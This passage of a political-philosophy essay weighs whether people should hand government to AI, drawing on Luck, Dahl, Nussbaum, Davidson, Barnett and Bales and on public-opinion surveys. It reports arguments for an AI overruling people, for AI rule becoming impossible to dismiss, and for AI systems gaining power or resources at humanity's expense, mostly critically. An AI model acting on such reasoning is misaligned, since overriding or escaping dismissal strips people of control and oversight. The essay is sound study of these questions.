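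Luck then imagines humanity growing decadent and deciding to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. An AI that could never act against human interests would let this happen, while one that could overrule people would stop it. Luck thinks the future in which the AI intervenes is clearly better. He concludes that we should want optimal rather than maximal freedom, meaning as much freedom as possible while a suitable ruler can still intervene when it is right to do so. Parents have this kind of power over their children, and most people think they should have it.

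The example persuades partly because Luck tells the reader that the AI is right. People living under such an AI would hear the same justification if it were wrong, and they could do nothing about it in either case. Children, by contrast, grow up, and laws limit what their parents may do to them until then. Luck does show that other things can matter more than freedom, which many republicans accept. But he is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

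### Dahl's case against guardians

Plato proposed that wise guardians should rule for everyone's good. *On Democracy* (Dahl, 1998) calls this view the main rival to democratic ideas. Its supporters can accept that everyone's interests count equally. They claim only that experts know better how to serve those interests, as a doctor knows more than her patient about his illness.

Dahl, a political scientist, answers that a patient who follows his doctor's advice keeps the power to decide whether to have the treatment. Delegating some decisions to experts is different from giving up final control over the major ones, especially when a state enforces those decisions with prison or worse. Governing also involves choices that knowledge alone cannot settle. No expert can discover how much young workers ought to pay for the retired woman's pension, because the answer depends on how much weight each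 side's interests deserve.

Even guardians who knew all the answers would have to stay devoted to the public good, and Dahl thinks power would corrupt them within a few years or generations. He also asks who would choose the first guardians and their successors, and how anyone would remove bad ones.

AI weakens some of these objections. It might know far more than any human expert about the effects of a policy, and it need not share a human ruler's interest in getting rich or promoting their children. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, rejects Dahl's view that the people are as competent in moral matters as any elite, arguing that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of. If so, the gap between AIs and people could be even larger. But Shaveko also attributes to Dahl the argument that only the people can say who belongs to the elite, and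 greater intelligence doesn't remove that objection. Somebody would still have to decide which AI is wise enough to rule, and whoever trains it could give it their own values.

Dahl could probably accept the AI government as long as its citizens could dismiss it, because they would still have the final say. He would reject it once they lost that power. His reasons are mostly about protecting people's interests. He argues that people without a voice in government will find their interests neglected, and quotes John Stuart Mill's complaint in 1861 that Parliament never looked at a question with the eyes of a working man. If an AI government did take everyone's point of view into account, and kept doing so for centuries, much of Dahl's case would disappear. He also counts moral autonomy and personal development among democracy's advantages, and those arguments would remain.

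### Having a choice and never using it

In *Creating Capabilities*, the philosopher Nussbaum (2011) values choice for its own sake. She judges a society by what each person is able to do and to be, and calls these real opportunities capabilities. She borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a fasting person and a starving person both go without food, but only the fasting person could eat. Citizens of the invented country resemble the fasting person while they keep a government they could dismiss, and the starving person once they can't dismiss it, even though they have everything they need.

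Nussbaum (2020) offers a list of ten central capabilities as a basis for constitutional thought, and one of them is control over one's environment. Its political part is the ability to participate effectively in the choices that govern one's life. Its material part includes being able to hold property and seek work on equal terms with others. Full automation would make the right to seek work hard to interpret, because everyone might have an equal right to apply for jobs that did not exist. This would satisfy the wording but give nobody an opportunity. Other capabilities on the list, such as play, friendship and practical reason, could survive without jobs. It therefore seems reasonable to treat paid work as replaceable, though that conclusion is not in Nussbaum's list.

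Nussbaum separates a person's trained abilities from the conditions that let her use them. A country may teach its citizens to argue about politics but forbid them to do it, or allow it but never teach them how. She also notes that people can lose an ability they have no chance to use. After sixty years without a serious contest for power, the citizens might not know how to run a party or check a budget. They could then be unable in practice to dismiss their government, even if the AI did nothing to stop them.

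Nussbaum's reasoning about slavery suggests that a majority should not be allowed to vote to make the AI government permanent. She says that nearly everyone who shares her approach would ban slavery even if a majority favoured it and the slaves had signed contracts. An AI government that treats people well is not slavery in the ordinary sense, but the vote would still give away the political capabilities of those who voted against it and of children not yet born.

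The three theories have different requirements for each kind of influence. Dahl considers elected officials' control of the army and police essential to democracy, but the other two entries in the last column are partly inference.

| Theory | Economic | Political | Epistemic | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-domination | An income nobody can withdraw at will | An equal share in controlling the state | Public reasons for decisions, and places to challenge them | Enough that rulers must accept dismissal |
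| Dahl's democracy | No particular form | An equal say, with citizens keeping final control | A chance to understand public questions | Forces that obey elected governments |
| Nussbaum's capabilities | Property and access to work for each person | Effective participation for each person | Education, free speech and practical reason | Bodily safety, which others may provide |

Collective control can pass all three tests, as long as everyone has a real share in it. None of them requires one person's vote to decide an election or each household to own a weapon. But a world in which a thousand people controlled all the AI would fail all three, even though humans would still be in charge, because those thousand people would have as much power over everyone else as a ruling machine would.

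### When refusing to hand over would be a mistake

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson objects to the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. He writes that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could be much better in all these respects. Refusing to hand over control to it could therefore be "a grave mistake". He thinks it will become reasonable to see human decision-making as inefficient or dangerous, like letting a 10-year-old make big decisions.

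Refusing to hand over control to AI could do great harm. If an AI system could prevent 10,000 deaths a year by running a health service, keeping human managers for the sake of human control would mean that those people died. Davidson also thinks handing over control could increase people's effective control. A passenger who can't sail is more likely to reach the island she wants if she lets a captain steer.

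The passenger still chooses the island, however, which is close to what Dahl recommends. If people let AI make nearly every decision and kept only the power to set its broad aims and dismiss it, they would get most of the benefits Davidson describes. Nussbaum's theory also helps answer his comparison with a child. She allows a surrogate to vote for someone whose cognitive disability prevents them from choosing, but an adult who can choose does not lose that ability because a machine chooses better.

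The harder question is whether people should ever make the handover permanent. Keeping the power to dismiss has a cost, because citizens may use it foolishly. Suppose they wrongly dismiss a good AI government once a century and suffer ten bad years each time. Suppose also that the AI has a probability p of turning bad in any year. If nobody can dismiss it, it then stays bad for ever, and the expected number of bad years in the first T years is

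T − [(1 − p) + (1 − p)<sup>2</sup> + … + (1 − p)<sup>T</sup>]

If p is 0.1 per cent, a permanent handover produces about 5 bad years in the first century, compared with just over 10 if citizens keep the power to dismiss a bad government at the next election. Over a thousand years, however, the handover produces about 368 bad years, compared with roughly 104 if citizens keep that power.

Davidson could reply that the risk would fall, because AI systems would do research on making their successors more trustworthy. If the yearly risk began at 0.1 per cent and halved every decade, the chance that the government ever turned bad would stay below 2 per cent, and permanence would still be the better choice even over a thousand years. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether the risk falls and whether anyone can know that it has. Davidson himself wants strong evidence of deep alignment first,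 and Jan Kulveit's question about whom the AI serves also has to be answered before then.

The arithmetic counts only good and bad years. Anyone who thinks self-government is part of a good life would subtract something from every year, even a good one, under a government that nobody could dismiss. Even a small deduction adds up over a thousand years. Davidson implicitly assumes this deduction is close to zero, since he says what matters is whether decisions are good for people or are what people would have wanted.

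### The case for accepting a smaller share

Matthew Barnett goes further than Davidson and would accept AI systems that pursue their own goals. In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, he argued that a peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost relative power during the Industrial Revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. Barnett thinks that humans could likewise trade with AI systems and prosper while their share of power shrank. The systems might also be moral patients, meaning that their own welfare counts. He compares them to children, whom we allow to grow up and follow their own aims.

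Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what people would have to trade once machines could do everything better. Barnett answered that they would still own land, businesses and investments, as retired people do now. He added that the law would protect them from stronger AI systems, just as it protects each of us from everyone else, who together could easily rob or kill us. Turner objected that chimpanzees could not have designed a law that kept humans out of their forests, and that AI systems that earned higher returns would eventually own all the capital.

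Barnett's comparison with society has the same weakness as Guive Assadi's case for property rights, because AI systems could have laws that protected them from each other without protecting people. Barnett's moral argument also depends on AI systems being able to benefit. If they feel nothing, the resources they take benefit no one, and the aristocracy is a poor comparison because the people who gained from its decline were conscious.

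If AI systems do have welfare, the argument is much stronger, because a small human minority could hardly claim the right to rule billions of conscious beings forever. Bales (2024) argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that it might be just for AI systems to have more influence in such a society because they would outnumber people, but that this does not mean people should choose to create it. Similarly, parents owe their children a future, but that does not oblige anyone to have vast numbers of children.

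In Barnett's view, the AI government did not necessarily do anything wrong by becoming impossible to dismiss, as long as it became so lawfully and went on respecting people's rights and property. But the citizens never agreed to make it permanent. They didn't notice the change, and most people would not call that a voluntary transfer of power.

### Whether AI's gain must be people's loss

AI could become enormously capable without making people any less capable. Bales, a philosopher, traces the common assumption that any power AI gains must come from humans to two meanings of the word "power". Power over someone is the ability to make her do what she otherwise would not, while power to do something is the ability to act and achieve one's aims. A scientist who cures cancer gains power in the second sense, and so do the patients who recover.

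Power over others can be legitimate. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how her players train and who plays where. The players have agreed to this power, and it serves their interests. The AI government resembles the coach as long as its citizens can dismiss it.

Bales distinguishes three ways power can harm people. Domination is illegitimate power over them, incapacitation leaves them unable to build decent lives, and disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over where civilisation goes. The citizens who can't dismiss their AI government are dominated, and if all other countries are in the same position, humanity is also disenfranchised, but nobody is incapacitated. These distinctions explain why people can disagree so sharply about the same future. Barnett focuses mostly on whether individuals can still live well, while Pettit focuses on whether they have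 a master.

Bales applies these distinctions to AI systems that seek power and don't care about human welfare. Such systems might force people to work for them or suppress people as a threat. But they would have to be strong enough to control people and still weak enough to need their labour or be threatened by their resistance, and AI may never be at that stage. Trade might also take fewer resources than force. AI could still ruin people without controlling them, by taking the land and energy they live on. This is more likely if its goals have no natural limit, so that more resources are always better.

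In a milder case, people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. Humans would have good lives but no say in almost everything that happened. Bales leaves open whether to call this disempowerment, because the answer depends partly on whether the outcome would be bad. Nussbaum's theory gives little reason to object if people still govern the places where they live. Someone who thinks humanity ought to shape the long-run future would consider the outcome a vast loss.

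### What people say they want

Surveys can show whether the public shares the philosophers' concern with control. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults in June 2025 whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various activities. About three-quarters accepted at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and about two-thirds in developing medicines. But about six in ten wanted AI to have no role in decisions about how to govern the country, and nearly three-quarters wanted it to have none in advising people about their faith in God.

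Pew also found that about six in ten people wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, while fewer than one in five were comfortable with the control they had.

Pew did not ask about AI that was well aligned and wiser than any politician, so respondents were not rejecting Davidson's proposal. Many were probably thinking of chatbots that make mistakes. The answers also don't show whether people want more control because they value making their own choices or because they expect AI companies to cheat them.

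The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Almost nine in ten thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. This is control through an institution, the kind that Dahl and Pettit defend.

Trust in those institutions varies widely. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 per cent did, compared with 89 per cent in India and 44 per cent in the United States. Collective control will reassure people less where they think their government ignores them.

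People who distrust politicians may prefer a machine. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about giving some of their national parliament's seats to an AI with access to citizens' data. Among Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour. About two-thirds of Spaniards supported the idea, while 69 per cent of British respondents opposed it. Pew asked a different question four years later, so we can't tell from the two surveys whether opinion has changed. The results suggest that people answer differently when a question makes them think about a machine's faults than when it makes them think about politicians who have disappointed them.

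Even a perfect survey would only show what people wish for, and people can be wrong about what makes their lives go well. Some of the Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study gave high ratings to conversations that had apparently left them with false beliefs. People also adapt to their circumstances. After sixty years under an AI government, citizens might tell a pollster that they had all the control they wanted, and their children might not understand the question. Pettit would answer that being content does not make a slave free. To find out whether control itself makes lives better, researchers would have to compare people with the same income, safety and services but different amounts of control, and look at how they lived as well as what they said.
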